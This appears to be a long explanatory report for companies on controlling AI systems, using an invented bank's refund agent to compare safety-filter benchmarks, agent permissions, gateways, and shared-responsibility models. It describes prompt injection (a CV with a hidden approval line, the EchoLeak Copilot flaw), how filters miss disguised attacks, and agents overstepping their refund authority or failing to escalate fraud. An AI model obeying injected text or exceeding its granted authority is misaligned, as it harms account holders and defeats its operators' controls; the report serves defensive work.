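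The score is not a reliable probability. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared the confidence of six general language models with their accuracy and found all six overconfident, so fewer than nine in ten flags may be correct at a threshold of 0.9. Hu then fitted a single number per model on several hundred texts with known answers, which cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This correction makes the bank's threshold more meaningful, but it doesn't improve the filter's ability to tell texts apart because their ranking stays the same.

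### Classifiers, general models and pattern rules

Dedicated classifiers are usually small models trained only to spot harmful or manipulative text. Several model developers give them away, including Meta (Llama Guard and Prompt Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Nvidia (Nemotron Safety Guard). The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, publishes WildGuard. The bank can run any of these on its own machines. OpenAI offers a hosted moderation service for free, while Microsoft, through its Azure cloud, and the security company Lakera sell hosted services. AWS builds guardrails into Bedrock.

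A customer can also ask a general model such as GPT or Claude whether a text is harmful, which takes one or two sentences of instruction and no training. But if the model is hosted, the developer's safeguards may react to the texts the customer wants judged. When Waibl and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 requests involving harm to children, Google's systems blocked about 42 of them. The researchers counted a block as a correct verdict, which is fair for a benchmark. But a bank that forwards every suspicious message for judgement could look to the developer like a source of harmful requests.

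General models also don't always answer in the required form. One of OpenAI's smaller downloadable models, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the requests in the same tests. The bank has to decide in advance whether to let such requests through.

Pattern rules search for text of a known shape, which suits some personal data. A payment card number, for example, ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. Only one in ten random numbers passes that check, so a rule that uses it will ignore most order numbers and references. Pattern rules are fast, always give the same result for the same text, and are easy to explain to an auditor.

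Pattern-matching filters find only text with a fixed format, though. Nothing in "the widow at number 12 is three payments behind on her mortgage" matches a pattern, although any neighbour would know who she is. A pattern also can't show whether a card number belongs to the person reading it, so a rule that hides card numbers would hide an account holder's own number from her.

### The BELLS studies

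CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, has run two independent comparisons of filters. For the earlier one, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five filters then on the market with 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. Simply asking GPT-4 whether a prompt was harmful beat all five. According to CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, a free tool from the company Protect AI, caught 80% of the disguised prompts and 0.2% of the plain ones. (The paper's summary table has these two columns the other way round, but its breakdown by type of harm agrees with the leaderboard.)

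A filter built to recognise the form of an attack will naturally miss a harmful question asked plainly, so that result is less damning than it looks. BELLS-O, the 2026 successor, tests each dedicated filter only on the job it was built for. It compares 33 systems from 17 developers, five more systems than first announced. None of its three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, which is unusual in this field. They point out that another comparison, the AI Guardrails Index, comes from a vendor whose own products lead most of its categories.

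To test plain requests, Waibl and colleagues used 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. Every prompt was clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They repeated nearly all of these tests five times. Some of the results are below.

| Filter | Maker | Kind | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Delay per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
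| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Alibaba | Dedicated, downloadable | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | General, downloadable | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Dedicated, downloadable | 92.5% | 0.3% | 0.17 s |
| Lakera Guard | Lakera | Dedicated, hosted | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | General, hosted | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI | Dedicated, hosted | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s |
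| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | General, hosted | 74.0% | 0.0% | Not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Dedicated, downloadable | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety (one run) | Microsoft | Dedicated, hosted | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | Dedicated, downloadable | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

The best dedicated filter and the best general model scored too closely for the test to show which was better. Filters from well-known makers were not always good. All the general models got the same short instruction. In a separate trial, a longer one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 10 points but lowered GPT-5.2's by about 8.

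Delays from filtering add up in an agent. An agent handling a refund calls the model three times, so checking each input and output takes six checks. With Qwen3Guard, these would add about one second, not counting network time, and with GPT-5.2 about six and a half seconds.

The cost depends on how the bank runs the filter. In an earlier abstract, Waibl and colleagues described dedicated filters as about ten times cheaper than general models, but they have dropped that claim. A million requests would cost about $4 with Qwen3Guard on a fully busy processor, and about $64 with gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company. But the processor they used for the timed runs rents for $2.39 an hour, or about $1,700 a month, regardless of how many requests the bank receives. A small bank might therefore pay far more for Qwen3Guard than for gpt-oss-120b.

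Detection rates also vary by category, which overall rates don't show. On average, the 24 systems caught about 90% of requests involving weapons of mass destruction or harm to children, but only 74% in the category that includes scams, fraud and phishing, which matters a great deal to banks. In that category, OpenAI's free service caught 38% of requests, Llama Guard 4 caught half, and Qwen3Guard caught 93%.

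Waibl and colleagues included harmless requests packaged to look like attacks in their tests. The typical dedicated detector flagged half of them, while the typical general model flagged 14%. Lakera's filter caught 95% of the actual attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless lookalikes.

The order reversed for prompt injection. PIGuard, a free dedicated detector, caught 92% and wrongly flagged 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69%. The general models were at a disadvantage because they were told to judge whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained hidden commands. If the refund agent reads letters that account holders upload, the bank should still probably start with a dedicated detector for them.

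### Why general models do badly in another study

Hu's results look quite different from those in BELLS-O, where the better general models flagged almost nothing harmless. He tested general models and dedicated filters on about 200 items from each of seven public test sets, half harmful and half harmless. On the six sets suited to content filters, the general models missed 18% of harmful items on average and wrongly flagged 33% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, an older version of Meta's filter, missed 35% and wrongly flagged 5%.

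One reason is the choice of models. Hu tested six small and medium-sized downloadable models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their error rates vary so much that an average describes none of them well. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. For reference, Hu also ran two of OpenAI's hosted models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, which wrongly flagged 6% and 10% of harmless items but missed 25% and 19% of harmful ones.

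The test items differ as well. Both studies tested WildGuard, which wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless requests in BELLS-O and 13% in Hu's tests. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, whereas one of Hu's sets consists partly of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, and another includes harmless remarks about minority groups. In one example, two of the models flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents.

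Small models are also sensitive to the form of the question. Hu asked them to choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag). When he swapped the letters, the model switched from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse, in four of twelve combinations of model and test set.

The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their averages. Strong general models judge clear cases well, weak ones are erratic, and every kind of filter makes more mistakes on texts that sound harmful but aren't. The error rate the bank should expect depends on how much of its traffic sounds harmful.

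### One million requests

Suppose 100 of every million requests to the bank are harmful. At Hu's rates, Llama Guard 3 catches about 66 of them. It also flags 4.8% of the other 999,900, which is about 48,000 harmless requests. About one flag in 730 is correct. If reviewing each flag took a minute, staff would need about 800 hours.

The average general model in the same study would catch 82 harmful requests and flag about 329,000 harmless ones. It would catch 16 more harmful requests than Llama Guard 3 but raise 281,000 more false alarms, or about 17,000 for each extra catch.

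Hu scores a filter as (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of requests that are harmful, λ is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss, and a lower score is better. With π at 0.0001, the average general model is the better choice only if one miss is worse than 17,000 false alarms. That might be true for requests about biological weapons, which the developer's classifiers already cover, but it is absurd for rude messages.

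Harmful requests are so rare that a filter's overall performance depends mostly on its false alarm rate. Among the general models, OLMo scores best under Hu's formula when harmful content is below about 5% of traffic, even though it misses more than half of that content.

Human review can reduce the errors if the bank sends the right texts to staff. When Hu set aside the half of the items about which the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, was least confident, the model's error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For the bank, however, setting aside half the traffic would mean sending 500,000 requests to staff.

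### Adding another filter

The bank might combine Llama Guard 3 with a general model and block whatever either one flags. If their errors were independent, together they would let through about 6% of harmful requests (0.345 × 0.182) and about 64% of harmless ones (0.952 × 0.671), so the bank would wrongly block about 36% of harmless requests. It could instead block only what both flag.

| Arrangement | Caught, of 100 harmful | Wrongly flagged, of 999,900 harmless |
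| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66 | 48,000 |
| Average general model alone | 82 | 329,000 |
| Block if either flags | 94 | 361,000 |
| Block only if both flag | 54 | 15,800 |

Blocking only the requests that both models flag is also cheaper, because the general model judges only the 48,000 or so that Llama Guard 3 has flagged. At GPT-5.2's cost in BELLS-O, judging those would cost about $24, compared with about $490 for the full million.

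Assuming that the two filters miss requests independently is optimistic, because filters tend to struggle with the same subjects. In BELLS-O, the average detection rate was 66% for academic cheating and spam but above 90% for weapons of mass destruction. Suppose half the harmful requests are easy and half are hard. Llama Guard 3 misses 9% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and the general model misses 3% and 33.4%. Their overall miss rates are still 34.5% and 18.2%, but together they miss about 10% of requests, rather than the 6% expected under independence, because both fail mostly on the hard half. In the worst case, Llama Guard 3 misses everything the general model misses, and the pair catches no more than the general model alone.

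Overlap helps less with false alarms. Even if the general model also flagged every harmless request that Llama Guard 3 flags, the bank would still stop 33% of harmless requests.

Two filters built on the same model may also have the same blind spots. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French developer Mistral scored a suspicious 97%, and the researchers realised that another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After they had those prompts paraphrased, the score fell to 94%. If related models recognise each other's style, they may well share blind spots too, so the bank should choose filters from different families. Hu has published every model's decision on every item, so anyone can count how often two of his filters make the same mistake.

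The same caution applies to adding a guardrail on top of the developer's own safeguards, because someone who keeps rewording a request until the model answers is looking for a version that gets past both at once.

### Test conditions and the bank's traffic

The test items in both studies are mostly short, in English and complete in one message. BELLS-O also leaves out agents, real traffic and attacks spread over several messages. The bank's account holders write long complaints in several languages, and much of what they write is about theft, fraud, threats and debt. A filter might flag many of their messages, or it might flag few, because most questions to a bank are about opening hours and fees. At the two false-alarm rates measured for WildGuard, a million harmless requests would produce about 3,000 or about 131,000 false alarms.

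Some false alarms do more harm than others. A bank customer who writes that he can't face his debts any more may trigger the self-harm category, and a preset refusal would be one of the worst replies the bank could send. The guardrail should pass such messages to trained staff.

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but Waibl and colleagues calculate that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or 13,000 per million harmless requests. By the same method, the bank would need to test about 38,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

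The bank could estimate the filter's false alarm rate by running it in the background for a few days, blocking nothing, and having staff read a sample of the flags. Because harmful requests are rare, nearly all of the flags will be false alarms, so the share of requests flagged will be close to the false alarm rate. That rarity also makes the miss rate harder to measure, so the bank would have to add a few hundred invented scam messages to the stream and count how many the filter catches.

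A customer should repeat the exercise periodically, especially with a hosted filter, because the vendor can change it. Lakera's filter caught 7.8 percentage points more of the harmful replies than in a run about six months earlier. The increase may come from improvements to the filter or from changes in the test set-up.

### What a guardrail adds at the bank

The bank can write its own rules into a guardrail. It might forbid the refund agent to recommend investments and have a general model check each reply against that rule. Filters that look for harm in general are poor at this. In the 2025 study, none of the general models flagged more than 30% of the "expert advice" prompts, probably because such requests are a problem only where a rule forbids them. The bank would have to test its wording on the model it chooses, because Claude and GPT-5.2 responded so differently to a longer instruction.

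Confidential data is another reason to buy a filter. The bank's software can replace card and account numbers with placeholders before the text leaves its own machines, and put the real numbers back when it looks up the account. No developer can do this for the bank, because a developer's safeguards run only after the data has arrived. The detection rates above don't show how well any product does this. The "privacy" category in BELLS-O covers requests for help with stalking or spying, not card numbers in a reply. The AI Guardrails Index does cover personal data, but a vendor published that comparison.

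A guardrail also lets the bank apply one policy to all its models. The downloaded model that sorts documents may have no other filter for weapons, malware and abuse.

For the hosted models, the same filter largely repeats what the developer does, but it can still help because models don't always act on their own judgement. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classed as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half. Since then, developers have put classifiers around their strongest models. Outsiders can't buy Anthropic's classifiers as a separate product, so BELLS-O doesn't include them, and its results don't show how much a bank's filter would add to them.

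A sensible bank might therefore set a high threshold for flagging weapons questions on its hosted models, where a false alarm is much more likely than a correct detection, and focus on scams, personal data and its own rules. It would still need its own software to check what the agent tells customers about their fees.

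## Controls on what agents may do inside a company

A filter can pass a polite, accurate reply while the agent behind it refunds the wrong fee. To control what the agent does, the bank has to decide which systems the agent may use and when a person must approve its actions. It then has to enforce those decisions in software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

An agent that may refund up to $25 on its own could refund a duplicate card fee of $18. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes a ServiceNow demonstration that used the same limit. An $18 refund went through, but the software rejected a $40 refund because it was over the threshold for human review.

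### The agent's identity and permissions

The refund agent should have its own account on the bank's systems rather than use the login of the programmer who built it. ServiceNow's version is AI Passport, a digitally signed credential that lists the agent's identity, its permitted actions, the systems it may reach and the person responsible for it. A program without a valid credential can't reach the refund system. If the agent misbehaves, the bank can shut off its account without affecting anyone else's.

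A credential doesn't reliably identify an agent if someone has stolen it. Shared accounts cause a similar problem, because nobody can tell which of the agents using the account paid a refund. Even a genuine credential shows only who is making a request. Nashawaty (2026), in *AI governance shifts toward provable control*, compares a credential to an employee badge, which opens the building but doesn't entitle the holder to approve a payment.

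Permissions set what an agent's account may do. The refund agent needs to read fee records and return fees, but it doesn't need to close cards or change addresses, so the bank doesn't let it. If the agent tries to close a disputed card while refunding a fee, it gets an error. The bank can also limit the agent to the records of the person who has logged in.

Permissions mostly fail by being too broad, because programmers in a hurry grant whatever access gets the agent working. An agent that hands work to other agents can pass on the excess access. Sudeep Goswami, who runs the gateway company Traefik Labs, told Nashawaty that authority should shrink each time one agent passes a task to another. For example, a helper that looks up one month's fees doesn't need permission to refund them. Permissions are also coarse. The bank can allow the agent to refund fees, but it can't easily limit that permission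 to fees charged by mistake.

### The gateway and the Model Context Protocol

The agent needs a connection to the fee ledger. Companies increasingly make such connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Jones (2026) describes as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. The owner of a system runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions, such as "look up fees" and "refund a fee", and the information each one needs. The bank's application passes the model's request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the MCP kits for programmers, though automated systems probably account for many of them.

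A gateway is a checkpoint that these requests pass through. The bank can use it to set which agents can reach which servers, limit how many requests each may send and record every call. If the refund agent tries to open the staff payroll, the gateway blocks the request. But it controls only the traffic that reaches it. If a programmer gave the agent a direct database connection during testing and forgot to remove it, the gateway's records would show no sign of the agent's requests through that connection.

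The Model Context Protocol project now has a stable extension that lets a company grant access to the protocol's servers through its identity provider, the system that already manages staff logins. Previously, people had to sign in to each server separately. The extension makes it easier to remove access when someone leaves, but it doesn't check whether an agent's action, such as a particular refund, is right.

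### The check before the money moves

Just before the payment, ordinary software checks the request against the bank's rules. The account must belong to the person logged in, the ledger must show the fee twice, the bank must not have already refunded it, and the amount must be under $25. These checks don't use a language model, so a persuasive conversation can't change the result.

The $25 rule alone wouldn't prevent the scope violation in which an agent asked to refund one fee refunds a whole year of them. Twelve monthly fees of $18 come to $216, but each refund is under the limit. The bank therefore also needs a rule about totals, such as two refunds per account per month. Rules also fail in cases nobody thought of, such as two identical fees that may be a mistake or the correct charge for two cards.

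Some vendors sell agent identities and permission checks separately. The security company CrowdStrike has one product that gives agents identities and another that decides whether an agent may do something at a given moment, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike gives AI agents an identity provider* (2026).

### Approval, logs and the off switch

A $40 refund goes to a clerk for approval, which catches large errors if the clerk checks the ledger. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the clerk has nothing to check it against. A clerk who handles 200 approvals an hour has 18 seconds for each. Lowering the limit to $15 would also send the $18 refund to the clerk, but a longer queue probably means less careful reading. As with the intake forms, the bank can add a few wrong requests to the queue to see whether the clerks notice.

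The log records each request, tool call and result. The bank needs it to work out which refunds were wrong and who approved them, but it doesn't block anything by itself.

The bank also needs a way to stop the agent, and closing the chat window may not be enough. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that agents can keep working across several systems long after the user's first request. ServiceNow lets staff pause an agent by cancelling its current sessions, restrict it to approved tools, or deactivate it by revoking its credentials. Anyone who restores the agent has to record an explanation.

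*ServiceNow moves beyond control tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* (Techzine, May 2026) described ServiceNow's plan for an off switch that works on any company's AI as ambitious and technically very challenging. Monitoring an agent live requires support from the environment it runs in or changes to the application's code. Stopping an agent doesn't recover money already lost. An agent that handles 2,000 fee questions a month and goes wrong on a Friday evening will have handled about 170 more by Monday morning.

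### When an agent takes orders from a document

The bank's application sends the model one text containing the application's instructions, the account holder's message and any uploaded letter. The model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from everything before it. It has no separate channel for instructions, so it may treat a sentence in the letter as one, which is called prompt injection.

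David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a prompt injection attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025). A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. SQL injection is an older attack in which people type database commands into web forms. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending a visitor's text to the database in a form that it will never run as a command. David C argues that there is a good chance nobody will find an equivalent fix for language models, because they don't distinguish instructions from data. He also warns customers about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

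David C bases his argument on how the models work, and he allows that he could be wrong. Developers have made the attack harder. He credits Microsoft with showing that attacks succeed less easily when the application marks outside material as data. He also points to work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, on designing the system around the model to limit the attack. But he thinks that training and marking only add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that doesn't have one.

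Filters don't catch every injection. PIGuard caught 92% of them in the BELLS-O tests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten differently worded letters would get at least one past it 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), though the model might still ignore that letter. David C's advice on logs is useful here because attackers usually have to refine their attempts, and a run of failed tool calls can reveal an attack early.

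David C puts most weight on limiting the damage. The bank should assume that an attacker can use every tool the agent has, and work out the worst result. With all the checks above in place, the worst result is two refunds of up to $25 a month on the attacker's own account, which a bank can tolerate. If the agent could open everybody's records, the damage would be far more serious. He says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

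He also repeats a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the refund agent from issuing refunds, since account holders may not refund themselves. The bank can defend the exception only because its own software, not the model, checks that the fee appears twice.

### EchoLeak

A customer can do much less when the vulnerable agent is a product it bought. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. It could have let an outsider get a company's internal information without an employee clicking on anything. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft classified it as critical.

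Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim Security, a start-up that sells AI protection, discovered a flaw in Copilot in January 2025 after studying how the software works for about three months. Aim told Microsoft, the only party that could fix it. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished by June, when Aim published its findings. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered five months a very long time. He thought the fix took that long partly because the problem was so new that it took time to involve the right teams.

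Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, and Aim kept its research private until the fix was complete, so customers had nothing to install or decide. A governance platform could have shown Copilot as approved throughout. Even without knowing about the flaw, a careful customer could have reduced the possible damage by limiting the files that Copilot could open for each employee.

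### Three places to put the controls

The bank can use the settings that a developer provides, a platform it already pays for, or an independent product.

| | Developer's settings and logs | Platform the company owns | Independent product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | That developer's products | Agents that connect to the platform or run on devices it manages | Traffic that the company sends through it |
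| Best use at the bank | The general assistant's connections to documents and calendars | Finding agents and managing their logins | Checking the refund agent's tool calls |
| Main gap | Other developers' models | Agents on systems with partial support | Agents that bypass it |

Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how an administrator approves a tool connection once, after which employees get it in Claude through their existing groups and roles. This is convenient for the general assistant but does little for the refund agent, whose tools the bank's own application supplies. If the bank moves its assistant to another developer, it has to look for similar settings there and set them up again.

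Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. The product now gives agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others an identity in Microsoft's login system, which lets a customer revoke their access. In November this feature was still in preview, with the rollout due to finish in December, and the available functions varied by platform. Customers may therefore be able to see some of the 50 million agents but not fully control them.

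CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian on 1 September. It works from Windows and macOS computers themselves, listing the agents on them and blocking unauthorised ones. It could find an unapproved assistant on a programmer's laptop even if the assistant never sends anything through the bank's gateway.

ServiceNow starts from a company's records of its systems and approvals. In May, LeMagIT's *AI Control Tower* (2026) found that many of ServiceNow's important security functions were still under construction and that its discovery function covered only sources the customer had connected. AI Passport followed in October. ServiceNow can also adjust an agent's access whenever a supplier releases a new model version, according to IDM's *ServiceNow Extends AI Governance into Microsoft 365* (2026). This would be useful to a bank if a supplier's update changed how its assistant behaved, as happened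 with ChatGPT in April 2025.

Independent vendors include Traefik Labs, Kong and Zenity. A bank that uses models from several developers and clouds could put one vendor's gateway in front of all of them, and some regulated companies can't rely on a control service that runs outside their own systems. But the vendor starts with little knowledge of the business. Frontier notes that a product may block a tool call reliably but contain little information about the business obligation behind it. The bank's staff have to write the refund rules into the product and keep them current.

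### Controls bundled with other products

Many companies will get agent controls without choosing them. AI Central (2026), a newsletter, reports that Broadcom, Citrix, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow and the customer-service software company Genesys all released similar sets of controls within two weeks in late August and early September. Each set combined MCP connections, security rules and monitoring, and none was sold as a standalone product. Citrix includes its MCP gateway in the existing licence, Broadcom supplies its agent control only as part of VMware Private AI Cloud, and ServiceNow includes AI Control Tower in every package.

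The wave was less sudden than the newsletter suggests. ServiceNow had announced the inclusion in May, and on 1 September CrowdStrike still said it "will provide" its gateway. Customers should check which parts they can switch on now.

Bundling saves the bank money and spares it another supplier with access to its data. But it also gives the bank less reason to pay for an independent product, and the vendor of a bundled control may depend commercially on the companies whose agents it restricts. CrowdStrike protects Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and brings an OpenAI model into its own platform, as it announced in September. Its software is also coming to Anthropic's marketplace, where CrowdStrike says customers can pay with money already committed to Anthropic. There is no sign that these deals have weakened CrowdStrike's alerts, but a bank that uses CrowdStrike for an independent check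 on OpenAI's agents is relying on one of OpenAI's partners. Microsoft's position is more awkward because it sells agents, hosts models and now also registers and restricts agents.

Detection quality is also hard to judge. AI Central quotes CrowdStrike's claim to detect 99% of prompt attacks within 100 milliseconds, but gives no false alarm rate. A filter that catches nearly every attack may also flag most harmless prompts that resemble attacks, as Lakera's did in BELLS-O.

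Bundled controls work best on the seller's own systems, which leaves gaps in coverage. Broadcom's comes only with its private cloud, so the bank needs a different control for any agent it runs elsewhere. With three platforms, the bank might have to enter the $25 limit in three places, and someone who later raises it to $30 could easily miss one. ServiceNow says AI Passport uses open specifications so that other companies' products can issue and check the same credentials, which would help if competitors adopt those specifications.

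A vendor's independence may not last either. Frontier now lists Lakera with the security company Check Point, and CalypsoAI, another AI security specialist, with F5. A bank could build its own gateway instead. In a McKinsey survey that AI Central cites, 36% of financial services organisations had turned down at least one software purchase because they could build a replacement in-house with AI coding agents. The survey didn't cover whether those replacements went into use, and a gateway built in-house usually contains third-party code.

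### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is free software that programmers use as a gateway to hundreds of models. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two versions containing malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for passwords and keys on the machine it ran on and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch, an outside company, first reported it to PyPI, according to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026).

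Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check, so a company should check all installs up to that time.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to prepare releases. Stolen credentials then apparently let the attackers publish under LiteLLM's name. In March it still described these findings as provisional. It withdrew the bad versions, replaced its credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate and paused releases until it had rebuilt the process.

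For the bank, this would be a serious supplier failure, because a gateway may hold the keys to every model and tool behind it. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. A thief could have used those credentials to get into the bank's accounts directly, bypassing the gateway's rules. Stealing the one key held by a single refund agent would have exposed much less.

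Companies were at risk if they installed the newest version of LiteLLM that day. Some could have done so without knowing they used LiteLLM, because other agent software may install it automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because it fixes the exact version of each component, and neither were those who stayed on an older version.

### Scope violations that remain

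Some scope violations would get through even if the bank got every control right, with an agent that has its own identity and narrow permissions, a sound gateway that handles all its calls, rules that include a monthly cap, and clerks who read what they approve.

The agent's instructions allow it to refund only mistaken fees. If it refunds the second fee of a customer who really has two cards, it has exceeded its authority, but every check passes. The same error across 2,000 conversations at $18 each would cost $36,000 in a month without any account reaching its cap. A limit on the agent's total spending would catch that, if the company had set one.

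Two permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. The bank's agent may read the staff notes on an account and may write to the account holder, but nobody authorised it to tell her that a clerk once suspected her of fraud. Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* (2026) identifies a gap between securing agents technically and governing them at the business level. This case falls into that gap because the bank's staff know the rule but nobody has written it down.

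Developers can make such lapses rarer by holding back models that overstep in tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But they can't train a model to respect a limit the bank hasn't written down.

The hardest cases to control are those where the agent fails to act. Suppose a bank tells its agent to pass anything about fraud to a human. A customer asks for a refund of an $18 fee and mentions two payments she doesn't recognise. The agent refunds the fee but tells nobody about the payments. The gateway had no forbidden call to block, and the log contains only a correct refund. The bank will find out when a clerk happens to read the conversation or the customer calls about the payments.

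## How companies assign each control

The bank told its agent to pass anything about fraud to a human, but gave nobody the job of checking that the agent did so. Cloud customers have faced similar gaps for years. The usual remedy is a shared responsibility model, a list that assigns each security task to the supplier or the customer. Several companies and industry groups have drawn up versions for AI.

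### From cloud computing to AI

According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), many early cloud customers assumed that Amazon or their online software vendor would protect everything they stored with it. Amazon had to teach them that it secured the cloud itself and they had to secure what they put into it.

Who handles each control depends on how much of the system the customer buys. A company that rents bare machines manages the operating system and everything that runs on it, while a company that buys finished software leaves most of that to the supplier. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists four tasks that stay with the customer either way: protecting its data, managing user accounts, securing its own devices and choosing the settings.

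Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform is the model, the machines that run it and the service's own filters. The application is the program that connects the model to people and data, including its instructions, tools and safety checks. Usage is what people do with the system, so it covers staff training, access rights and rules about what data employees may enter. Microsoft generally makes whoever runs a layer responsible for its security.

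### How duties move with the purchase

The invented bank buys AI in three ways. Its general assistant is a finished product (software as a service, or SaaS). Its refund agent is the bank's own program running on a hosted model (platform as a service, or PaaS). The bank downloaded the model that sorts its documents and runs it on rented machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS).

The table below combines Microsoft's layers with the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS Open.

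| Task | General assistant (finished product) | Refund agent (hosted model) | Document sorter (downloaded model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model and test it for general dangers | Developer | Developer | Developer, before the download |
| Run the model | Supplier | Cloud host | Bank |
| Write the model's standing instructions | Supplier | Bank | Bank |
| Filter prompts and replies | Mostly the supplier | Host offers basic filters, bank adds its own | Bank |
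| Decide which data the system may use | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Train staff and set rules for use | Bank | Bank | Bank |

CoSAI also assigns responsibility for each kind of text that goes into a model. The customer is always responsible for what its own people type. In a finished product, the product's maker is responsible for the standing instructions and any documents the product retrieves. Assigning the retrieved documents to the maker is doubtful. If the general assistant quotes last year's fee schedule because the bank left it in a shared folder, only the bank can fix that.

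Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, move to a hosted model only if those don't meet a need, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. This advice helps Microsoft's sales, but it is reasonable for a company with few specialists. The drawback is that customers see less of the model's behaviour. CoSAI lists this among the risks of finished products, along with dependence on the supplier's safety systems. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT users through a finished product.

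Microsoft's diagram lists only two parties, Microsoft and the customer, but Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* points out that the cloud company didn't necessarily build the model it hosts. Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so a bank using Claude there could read "Microsoft" in the platform row and call the wrong company during an incident. Customers of other hosts may have no diagram. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI.

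### Where the models disagree

The models differ in how they use "responsible" and "accountable." SiliconANGLE gives the clearest definitions: the responsible party performs a task, the accountable party must answer for the result, and the liable party, as determined by contracts and courts, pays.

Sources disagree about who should filter prompts in finished products. In *Generative AI*, an early version for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Manral (2023) assigns application security and "a lot of the prompt filtering" to the company that uses the service. CoSAI assigns content filtering and safety systems to the supplier. Part of the difference may be terminology. Manral defines the user of an AI service as a company that builds applications with it, so he may have meant the software maker rather than the bank. A bank that took his list literally would buy a filter for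 its general assistant, while one that followed CoSAI might not.

For prompt injection, Microsoft's training text tells the customer to check inputs, control access and monitor the system. CoSAI splits the duty among four parties:

- The developer answers for how easily the model falls for hidden instructions, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud host answers for keeping customers' systems apart, so that an attack on one doesn't spread.
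- Whoever builds the application answers for its filters and for limiting what data the model can reach.
- The company that deploys it answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may open and having a plan for incidents.

The World Economic Forum adds that model creators should test for prompt injection while building the model. CoSAI's list is more complete than Microsoft's, since only the developer can train a model to resist prompt injection. For the refund agent, though, the two lists lead to nearly the same result. The bank both built and deploys the application, so it fills two of CoSAI's four roles, including responsibility for the controls that limit the damage.

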